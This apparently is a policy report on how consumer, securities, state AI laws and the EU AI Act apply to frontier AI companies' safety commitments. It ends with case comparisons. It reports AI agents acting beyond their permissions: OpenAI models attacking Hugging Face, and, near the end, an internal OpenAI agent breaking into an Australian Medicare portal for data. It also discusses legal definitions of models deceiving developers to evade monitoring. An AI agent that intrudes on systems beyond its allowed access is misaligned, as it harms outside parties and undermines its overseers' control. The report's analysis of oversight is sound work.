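Courts can force a company to hand over documents or pay damages, which METR and the White House task force can't do. A promise can matter in court even if no AI law mentions it, because general laws against misleading customers and investors already apply. But customers and investors can't sue just because a company behaved less safely than they had hoped. The table describes the main legal routes in the United States.

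| Law | Who can use it | What they must show | Must they prove intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices | No |
| State consumer-protection laws | State officials and often customers | Much the same; private claimants usually need to have lost something, such as money | Usually not |
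| Securities Act, section 11 | Investors whose shares came from the offering | The registration statement, which includes the prospectus, was false or misleading on an important point when it took effect | No |
| Securities Exchange Act, Rule 10b-5 | Investors who bought or sold shares, and the securities regulator | A false or misleading statement on an important point; investors must also show reliance and a loss it caused | Yes, or recklessness |

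#### Misleading customers

A claim about present facts is the easiest to challenge. If a company tells customers that its weapons filters run on every platform and they don't, the statement is false whether or not the company knew. If the company wrote that it "will strive" to run them everywhere, a claimant would have to show that it wasn't trying.

To show that a company's promise about the future was deceptive, a claimant usually has to prove that the company never meant to keep it, or that the company misdescribed what it was already doing. Breaking the promise later is not enough by itself. A company that changes its framework openly, with a dated list of changes, is therefore fairly safe from this kind of claim.

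Customers also have to show that the promise mattered to them. A hospital that chose a model because of its security commitments might be able to do so. Someone who pays for a chatbot to help with essays has probably never read the company's safety framework, and would struggle to show that they lost money when the company broke a rule about testing for pathogen risks.

The FTC can order a company to stop misleading people without finding a customer who lost money, and it can seek penalties if the company disobeys the order. This makes it better placed than most customers to act on a broken safety promise, if its leaders want to.

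#### Misleading investors

Google's parent company, Alphabet, has long been subject to the rules for listed companies, and Anthropic has been since 19 November 2026. Even before trading began, the listing led Anthropic to disclose in its prospectus, and apparently nowhere else at the time, that it had met its automated-research threshold. If it had left this out, investors could later have argued that it had hidden something important.

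In October, Anthropic warned only that it could miss an acceleration, but in November it admitted that it had already missed one. Securities law may also explain this admission. American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by calling a danger merely possible when it has already occurred, so the October wording was risky. The threat of a lawsuit may have led to a clearer admission than the Responsible Scaling Policy had.

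Cautious wording helps protect a company under the same law. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor who read this would have difficulty claiming later that the company hadn't disclosed the danger. Federal law's special protection for forecasts doesn't cover an initial public offering, but courts apply a similar principle when a company attaches specific warnings to its predictions.

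The law also gives opinions some protection. Anthropic's rating of a risk as "low" is an opinion, and the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about its basis that investors need to understand it. A gap between private and public wording, like the one METR found, is therefore a legal risk. Anthropic later disclosed that it had met the threshold, which makes a claim based on that gap much harder.

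Securities law is also poorly suited to enforcing safety commitments because it compensates investors for their losses, not the public for harm. If a company breaks a safety promise and its shares rise, its investors have lost nothing, even if the company has put the public in danger. They may be much more upset if it delays a profitable model to keep the promise.

Anthropic's legal form gives it some protection from that second complaint. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so a member of the public who thinks Anthropic has put profit before safety cannot. At a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Courts also defer heavily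 to directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest.

#### The class action over Hugging Face

People harmed by an AI system may be neither customers nor shareholders of the company that built it. This complicates any attempt to use OpenAI's safety promises in the class action over the Hugging Face incident. Someone whose data or business is harmed in a break-in will rarely have read the Preparedness Framework, so it would be hard to argue that its promises deceived them.

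A negligence claim can succeed even if nobody believed the company's promise. The claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and caused them a loss that the law compensates. In a class action, the claimants' cases must also have enough in common for a court to hear them together, which is harder to show if they suffered different kinds of loss.

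In such a case, a safety framework could serve as evidence of what the company knew. OpenAI had described autonomous cyberattacks as a severe risk more than a year before its models attacked Hugging Face, so it would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen one. It could respond that it had followed its own published precautions, or that the framework set a higher standard than the law requires. A more specific framework makes it easier for both sides to argue about whether the company followed it, so a company's lawyers may want to keep the next version vague.

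## What the law requires in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

Customers and investors can rarely sue over a broken safety promise unless it misled them or cost them money. A public authority enforcing one of the four AI laws only has to show that the company broke a legal duty. But legislators let the companies decide much of what those duties require.

The New York and Illinois laws share most of their definitions with California's SB 53, and all three laws mainly require companies to publish their safety practices and follow them. The EU's AI Act also requires companies to reduce the risks from their models, and it lets a regulator take a model off the market.

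| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Computing power used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁵, or designation by the European Commission |
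| Annual revenue at which the main duties apply | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No threshold |
| Before release | Publish a transparency report | Publish a transparency report | Publish a transparency report with machine-readable summaries | Test the model and reduce its systemic risks |
| Internal use | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Same | Same | Unsettled for models the company never releases |
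| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 | No, but the Code calls for outside evaluations |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes | Yes, under a general EU directive |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | AI Office, part of the Commission |
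| Who seeks or imposes the main fines | Attorney General, in court | Attorney General, in court | Attorney General, in court | Commission |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

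### California's SB 53

AGORA's online archive of AI laws includes the full text of SB 53, under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all far above that figure.

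The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- with no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
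- the model escapes the control of its developer or user

SB 53 covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. It is also stricter about comparisons with competitors. It excludes the risk from information that people can already find in much the same form, but only if they can find it outside other general-purpose AI models. A company therefore can't claim the exclusion on the grounds that a rival's chatbot already gives the same answer.

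#### A framework the company writes and must then follow

California requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework that explains how it deals with ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, security for unreleased weights, and the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight. The state doesn't set the thresholds or decide whether the safeguards are strong enough.

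California's SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, but the company can change that framework without anyone's approval. Suppose the framework promises two weeks of outside testing before every release. If the company releases a model after one week of testing, it has broken the law and could have to pay up to $1 million. It could instead cut the promise to one week and release the model the next day. Because this is a material change, the company would have to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

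This approach works best against a company that breaks a specific promise in its framework without changing the text, and does much less about one that promises little or writes vaguely. It still fills an important gap, because under the voluntary system no official could fine a company for ignoring its own framework.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. The ban should cover system cards, blog posts and voluntary policies too, because it isn't limited to the framework the law requires. The Attorney General doesn't have to show that a customer believed the statement. A statement made in good faith is lawful if it was reasonable in the circumstances, which probably protects a company that rated a risk "low" on decent evidence and turned out to be wrong.

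#### Release and internal use

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card or model card can serve as the report, so companies that already publish thorough ones have little extra to do.

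"Deploy" means making the model available to someone outside the company, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, so giving the model to testers doesn't trigger the duty to report. In a staged deployment, the report is due when the first outside customers get the model, even if the public release is months away. The law sets no minimum time between the report and the release, so a company could publish both at the same time.

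A large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of its risk assessments covering internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests. Companies may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material from the documents they publish if they describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

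#### Incidents

The 15-day deadline applies to "critical safety incidents", which SB 53 defines narrowly. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

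If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the best model in California, the definition of the first kind wouldn't require the company to report the theft until someone was hurt. By then the state might have lost months it could have used to prepare.

From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on incidents, with the information anonymised and combined, so the public may learn that a model deceived its developer but not which model it was.

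#### Whistleblowers and fines

SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of SB 53. The list doesn't include journalists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported a problem. Every quarter, they must share the reports with officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

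An employee who suffers retaliation for making a report can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. This is a strong protection, because an employer can usually find another reason to dismiss someone.

Only the Attorney General can seek the law's civil penalties, which depend on the violation's severity. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer, and a far smaller share of revenue for the three companies here. Several violations could bring a larger total, but the law has no rule for counting them, so a company that skipped the same promised test on five models might have committed one violation or five.

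California nearly required audits as well. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version of the bill called for an audit at least once a year, with a summary for the Attorney General. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists changes made to meet opponents' concerns. These changes removed the independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

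### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature originally passed a much stricter bill in June 2025. It would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after she and legislators agreed to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

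The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not ban unreasonably risky models. It follows California's approach, including the duty to follow a self-written framework and the ban on false statements. Its framework requirement is slightly stricter, since developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject.

New York's law differs most clearly from California's in its deadline for reporting incidents. Both states define an incident the same way, but New York requires a developer to report within 72 hours of deciding that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so, while California allows 15 days. A developer in New York therefore can't wait for a complete investigation before reporting. In practice, a company that operates the same model in both states will have to meet New York's deadline.

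In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White describe this deadline as a marked departure from California's law. New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules and consider further reporting requirements. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law's main definitions, so New York can respond faster if companies' reports are uninformative.

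Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the new office and pay a share of its costs. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not the safety of its models, and the act doesn't provide for the office to refuse a filing on safety grounds. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

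The RAISE Act has no audit requirement and no whistleblower section. Other laws may give employees in New York some protection, but unlike California's law, the act doesn't require companies to provide an anonymous reporting channel.

### Illinois's SB 315

The Illinois bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind.

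Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to publish and follow a framework starts a year later. The duty to publish transparency reports has no separate date, so it appears to begin in 2027, even though the reports must summarise assessments under a framework that Illinois won't yet require. Companies covered by SB 53 will already have a framework, so the gap probably won't matter much to them.

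#### The annual audit

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the audit requirement as the Illinois law's most significant difference from the California and New York laws. A large developer must hire an independent third party to carry out an audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have relevant competence, including experience working with experts on frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the audit's result.

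The act doesn't define "financial interest". Accenture's commercial interest in Claude might make this condition hard to meet if Anthropic wanted Accenture as its auditor.

The developer must give the auditor all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must cover whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations and the reasons for them, the developer's internal controls, and the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

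This would solve one problem with METR's reviews of Anthropic, because Anthropic couldn't avoid audits altogether by withdrawing an invitation. It wouldn't solve the problem of redactions, because even the Attorney General gets only a redacted report under the audit provisions. The state might still obtain the full text by other legal means.

The auditor also judges whether the company met its legal duties, including following its framework, not whether its models are safe. A company that promises a weak safeguard in its framework and applies it perfectly can pass the audit. An audit can still find failures that the company doesn't know about, such as a filter that isn't running where the company promised to use it.

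#### Reports, staff and penalties

Illinois has the same 72-hour deadline as New York, starting when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief. It also requires a yearly disclosure statement and has the same $1,000-a-day fine for failing to file one. Failing to hire an auditor is itself a violation.

Neither Illinois nor California clearly protects whistleblowers better. Both states require an anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports, in almost the same words. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) cites these three requirements to argue that Illinois's protections are stronger. Illinois also amends its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who reports a breach of the new act in good faith. California's SB 53 has its own rules on the burden of proof and legal fees, which the Illinois act lacks.

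### The EU AI Act

The EU's rules cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models, those that could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

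The provider of such a model must:

- evaluate it, including by adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- document serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

The biggest difference between EU law and the state laws is that the EU requires companies to reduce risk. The EU's AI Office can ask whether a company's safeguards are good enough, while in California a company meets its main duty by publishing a framework and following it, even if the framework is weak.

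The rules on internal use are less clear. The duties generally apply once a provider places a model on the EU market, and the act exempts research, testing and development before that point. But one of the act's recitals (explanatory passages before the main text) suggests that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A company that used a powerful model only for its own research could argue that the act didn't apply, and the AI Office could cite the recital in response.

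#### The Code of Practice

The duties are compulsory but broad, so the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Signing is optional. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the act, while companies that don't sign must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. When Anthropic announced that it intended to sign, it argued that the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability.

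The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess risks from cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Signatories must define risk tiers and criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. They may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find the risks acceptable. METR (2025) turned these requirements into a sample framework that developers can adapt.

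The company still makes the first judgement, as under a voluntary framework, but the AI Office can disagree. The company must normally send the office a detailed report on the model by the time the model enters the market. Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or they searched early and couldn't find any.

The code sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved:

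| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A signatory therefore has to report a serious theft of model weights even if nobody has been hurt, a case the American definition leaves out. When someone dies, New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours, while a signatory has ten days.

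#### The AI Office's powers

The Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a dangerous model. If an evaluation gives serious grounds for concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

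The act calls these measures "requests", but a company that ignores one can face a fine. The Commission may first hold talks with the company, and if the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. California also makes companies' promises legally binding, but without a regulator examining them first.

A company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. That is large enough to affect a decision about a release, while a single fine of $1 million probably is not. The Commission can remove a model only from the EU market, so the company could keep offering it in the United States.

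The EU also protects people who report breaches of the act. Its general whistleblower directive covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as imminent danger to the public.

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring. The proposal left the core duties for models with systemic risk in place.

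As of early December 2026, no fine against OpenAI, Anthropic or Google under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models appears to be public. The EU's enforcement powers were only four months old at that point, so it is too early to conclude that the laws are weak in practice. The companies also can't yet know how strictly officials will interpret the vaguer duties.

### How the companies adapted

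Anthropic outlined its compliance plans on 19 December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, for which its voluntary policy now has no thresholds. Anthropic wrote that the voluntary policy would continue to reflect its view of best practice, even where it differed from the law.

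In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later it openly dropped its general promise to pause. Even if that promise had been in the compliance framework, SB 53 would only have required Anthropic to publish the change and a justification.

Williams and Freund think the Risk Reports Anthropic already produces contain broadly the same information as the summaries companies must now send to California and the reports the EU code requires. The main difference is that the public can read the Risk Reports.

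OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its official framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of the framework that the EU code requires. It has three tiers each for cyberattack, weapons and loss of control. The higher tiers for cyberattack and weapons use much the same wording as "High" and "Critical" in OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, but the two documents contain different commitments.

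| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage |
| Model at the top level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified strict enough safeguards | No explicit halt; OpenAI may approve further development if the remaining risk is acceptable |
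| Release | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | No release if the remaining risk is unacceptable, unless further measures sufficiently minimise it |
| Harmful manipulation | Not a tracked risk | Covered, but without defined tiers |
| Who oversees changes | OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision | OpenAI's legal staff run the process, and two boards or board committees oversee material changes |

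The document OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53 therefore omits the company's strongest promise, to halt development of a Critical model. On OpenAI's reading, breaking that promise would not by itself violate the law.

A prosecutor could argue that SB 53 also covers the Preparedness Framework, because the law defines a framework as documented procedures for assessing, managing and reducing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework seems to fit that description. OpenAI also writes that its legal document and the Preparedness Framework "together describe" its practices, and the legal document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on deployment decisions. Until a court decides, it is uncertain how much of the Preparedness Framework OpenAI is legally bound to follow.

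A reasonable case for separate documents is that companies would probably make fewer ambitious promises if each one could lead to a fine. But the separation also lets a company choose which promises the state can enforce. The ban on false statements limits this freedom somewhat, because a company can't lie about following its voluntary policy either.

OpenAI has also adapted its organisation. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the legal provider of its models in the EU, and that company's directors oversee systemic risk there. OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if, for example, a stronger model is due within a month. Google does not appear to have published a comparable explanation of how its voluntary framework relates to these laws.

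### What none of the four laws requires

No company needs a government licence or safety approval before it releases a frontier model in California, New York, Illinois or the EU. The states require reports and filings, and the EU's AI Office can intervene once a model is on the market.

None of the laws sets a maximum probability of catastrophe or requires staged deployment, a minimum testing period, or a pause in development when a model reaches a particular level of ability. The EU act requires providers to reduce systemic risks, which might make a pause necessary in an extreme case, but it leaves that judgement to the provider and the AI Office.

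The three state laws don't give officials the power to test models themselves, so they have to rely on companies' reports, whistleblowers and, in Illinois from 2028, auditors. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but the laws' civil penalties for breaking the main duties apply only to large developers.

The state laws passed partly because they resembled what AI companies were already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington research institute's comparison that runs to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

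### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration wants a single national approach and has tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on enforcing them from a budget bill. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous.

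An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a federal law can override one (pre-emption), and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with the Constitution. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding the three state acts. A bipartisan House bill from July 2026, described in the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, would require audits and transparency reports nationally.

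The companies have reason to want a national law because they would otherwise have to track different deadlines and filings in each state. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, has also called for a federal standard. The effect of a federal law on safety would depend on whether it lets states set stricter requirements.

The states have planned for federal rules that don't override their laws. California and New York can let a developer meet their incident reporting rules by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard also requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as those Illinois requires.

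## Five cases compared under the voluntary frameworks and under the law

Suppose in December 2026 one of the three companies skips an assessment, releases a poorly protected model, loosens its framework, keeps a dangerous model for its own use, or lets an agent break into someone else's computers. The comparison uses the documents in force that month. It assumes the company is large enough for all four laws to cover it and has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

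The possible penalties are much the same in every case. The voluntary frameworks impose no penalties. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, under section 22757.15 of the state's Business and Professions Code (the other five-digit sections cited here are in the same code). The EU maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101 of the AI Act. The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027.

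### A release with no published assessment

Google DeepMind promises to test a new frontier model before its first external release (section 1.3.2), but its framework doesn't oblige it to publish the results. Anthropic must publish an analysis only if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed (section 3.1). Otherwise it can wait for its next Risk Report, which might be six months away. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits it to publishing test results for major releases, and OpenAI repeats the promise in section 4 of its governance framework.

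For Anthropic and Google, section 22757.12(c) of California's law adds a duty to publish a report by the day of release. The duty depends on the computing power used in training, so a company can't avoid it by calling a model experimental or saying it isn't at the frontier, as Google and OpenAI did in 2025. If the report was missing, the Attorney General could sue as soon as the model was out. Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act requires the company to evaluate the model, but under the code the company reports the results to the AI Office, so the public may see much less than it would under California's law.

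It is easy to prove that a report is missing, but harder to prove that it is incomplete. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra assigned none of the risk tiers in OpenAI's governance framework and had no section on loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law.

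OpenAI has a reasonable defence on the tiers, because under section 2.2 of its framework it uses them "where appropriate and practicable". The lack of a loss-of-control assessment is harder to defend. Both OpenAI's framework and California's definition of catastrophic risk cover loss of control, and the law requires a summary of the assessments made under the framework. OpenAI could reply that it reported relevant tests, such as whether the model could evade monitoring, under other headings in Astra's system card. If a court found one violation for each of the three releases, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

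### A crossed threshold and safeguards that outsiders think are weak

All three frameworks leave the final judgement to the company (section 2.1.2 of Google DeepMind's framework, section 2.5 of OpenAI's governance framework and section 3.4 of Anthropic's policy). A company that follows its procedure and honestly thinks its safeguards are good enough has kept its promise, even if most outside experts disagree.

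Anthropic gives those experts the largest role. Under section 3.6, it must obtain a full external review when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the redactions would stop a reader from judging the risk. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can criticise the safeguards and redactions but can't delay the release.

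This rule may soon apply for the first time. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the automated-research threshold, and its next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. However, the finding was about expected progress, not a particular model, so Anthropic could argue that none of its current models triggers the rule.

State law mostly requires what the company has already promised here. To win a case, the Attorney General would have to show that the company failed to follow its framework, or that it made false or misleading statements about its safeguards, which section 22757.12(e) prohibits. Anthropic also promises a third-party review about once a year (section 4), but that review, like the future Illinois audit, would check whether the company followed its rules, not whether the rules were strict enough.

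The EU adds a duty to reduce the risk itself (Article 55(1)(b)). Officials can enforce it by evaluating the model (Article 92) and then requiring better safeguards or withdrawal (Article 93). The act sets no deadline for this work, so the model could be on sale for months before officials decide. By then the company may have released a successor. The EU's power is therefore probably most useful against weak safeguards that a company plans to reuse in later models.

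### A framework weakened a week before a release

Anthropic must publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect (section 4). The public would therefore learn of the change before the release, as it did when Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. OpenAI gives itself 30 days to publish a material change to its governance framework (section 7.1), the same limit as in California's section 22757.12(b). OpenAI could therefore change the text on 1 March, release the model on 8 March and publish the change on 31 March. At Google DeepMind, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review a new version, but section 5.1 of its framework sets no deadline for publishing it.

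Anthropic's promise is stricter than state law on timing, but looser about changes in practice that don't alter the policy's text. If Anthropic stops using a safeguard it described in a Risk Report, section 3.2 generally lets it wait until the next report to say so.

California's Attorney General might still have a case if the company released the model while the old framework was on its website. The state could argue that the company had to follow the published version until replacing it, or that leaving the old text up misled the public. No court appears to have ruled on either argument. The state would have little basis for either one if the company published the new text before releasing the model.

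In the EU, a signatory must give the AI Office its updated framework within five business days of confirming it (Measure 1.4 of the code's safety and security chapter). In this example, the office would receive it at about the time of the release. More importantly, rewriting the framework changes the company's main duty in California but not its duty under Article 55.

### A dangerous model used only inside the company

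The frameworks treat this case differently depending on why the model is dangerous. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis of a riskier internal model within 30 days, but only for risks from misalignment and automated research, so the promise doesn't cover a model that is dangerous because it could help someone make a biological weapon. For that danger, Google DeepMind relies on its ordinary staff controls. Only OpenAI promises to halt development, at its Critical level, and none of the four laws contains an equivalent.

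The companies promise more when the danger comes from the model acting on its own or speeding up AI research. Google DeepMind requires internal approval before high-risk uses (section 3.1.2), and Anthropic's 30-day promise applies. When Anthropic decides what a Risk Report must cover, it also automatically treats any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research as significantly riskier (section 3.1).

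California also requires the company to inform the state through confidential summaries, under section 22757.12(d). If the company began using a model the day after sending one summary, the state might not hear about it for another three months, and SB 53 gives officials no power to order the company to stop. Anthropic's 30-day promise is faster and public.

Google DeepMind also says it will "aim to share" information with governments if a model at a Critical Capability Level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety (section 5.2). This wording does not firmly commit the company to warning anyone, even about a risk this serious.

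EU law is unsettled on this point because the research exemption in Article 2(8) and the explanatory text in recital 97 support different conclusions.

Employees may be the only people who can warn others quickly. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees, or job candidates, from speaking publicly about safety (section 4). This promise covers more people than SB 53's whistleblower protections, but SB 53 lets a covered employee sue over retaliation, a right that a voluntary policy doesn't clearly give.

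### The break-in at an Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website shows how internal use of an AI model can harm outsiders. In June 2026, an internal agent without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by Services Australia. Most of the dates below come from documents released in parliament, which Information Age describes in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

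| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in California) | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past training and test runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email |
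| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of the breach |
| By 24 September | The government tells the public |

Services Australia therefore received no warning for 83 days, including at least 29 days after OpenAI knew. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account. OpenAI conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

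The known damage was limited. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or passwords. But Services Australia couldn't check this or fix the flaw until it knew about the breach.

#### Which reporting duties could have applied

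None of the three companies promises in its framework to tell the victim of a break-in. OpenAI comes closest, saying in section 2.6 of its governance framework that it will consider whether the law requires a report and whether other outreach is "advisable".

The reporting duty in section 22757.13 of SB 53 depends on the developer and its model, so the breach isn't excluded because the victim was in Australia. But it probably falls outside the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody appears to have died or been injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and OpenAI described a break-in in its email without suggesting that the agent had deceived the company.

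California's treatment of the attack on Hugging Face supports this reading. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The attack involved hundreds of agents over about two and a half days, so the Medicare breach would be even less likely to qualify.

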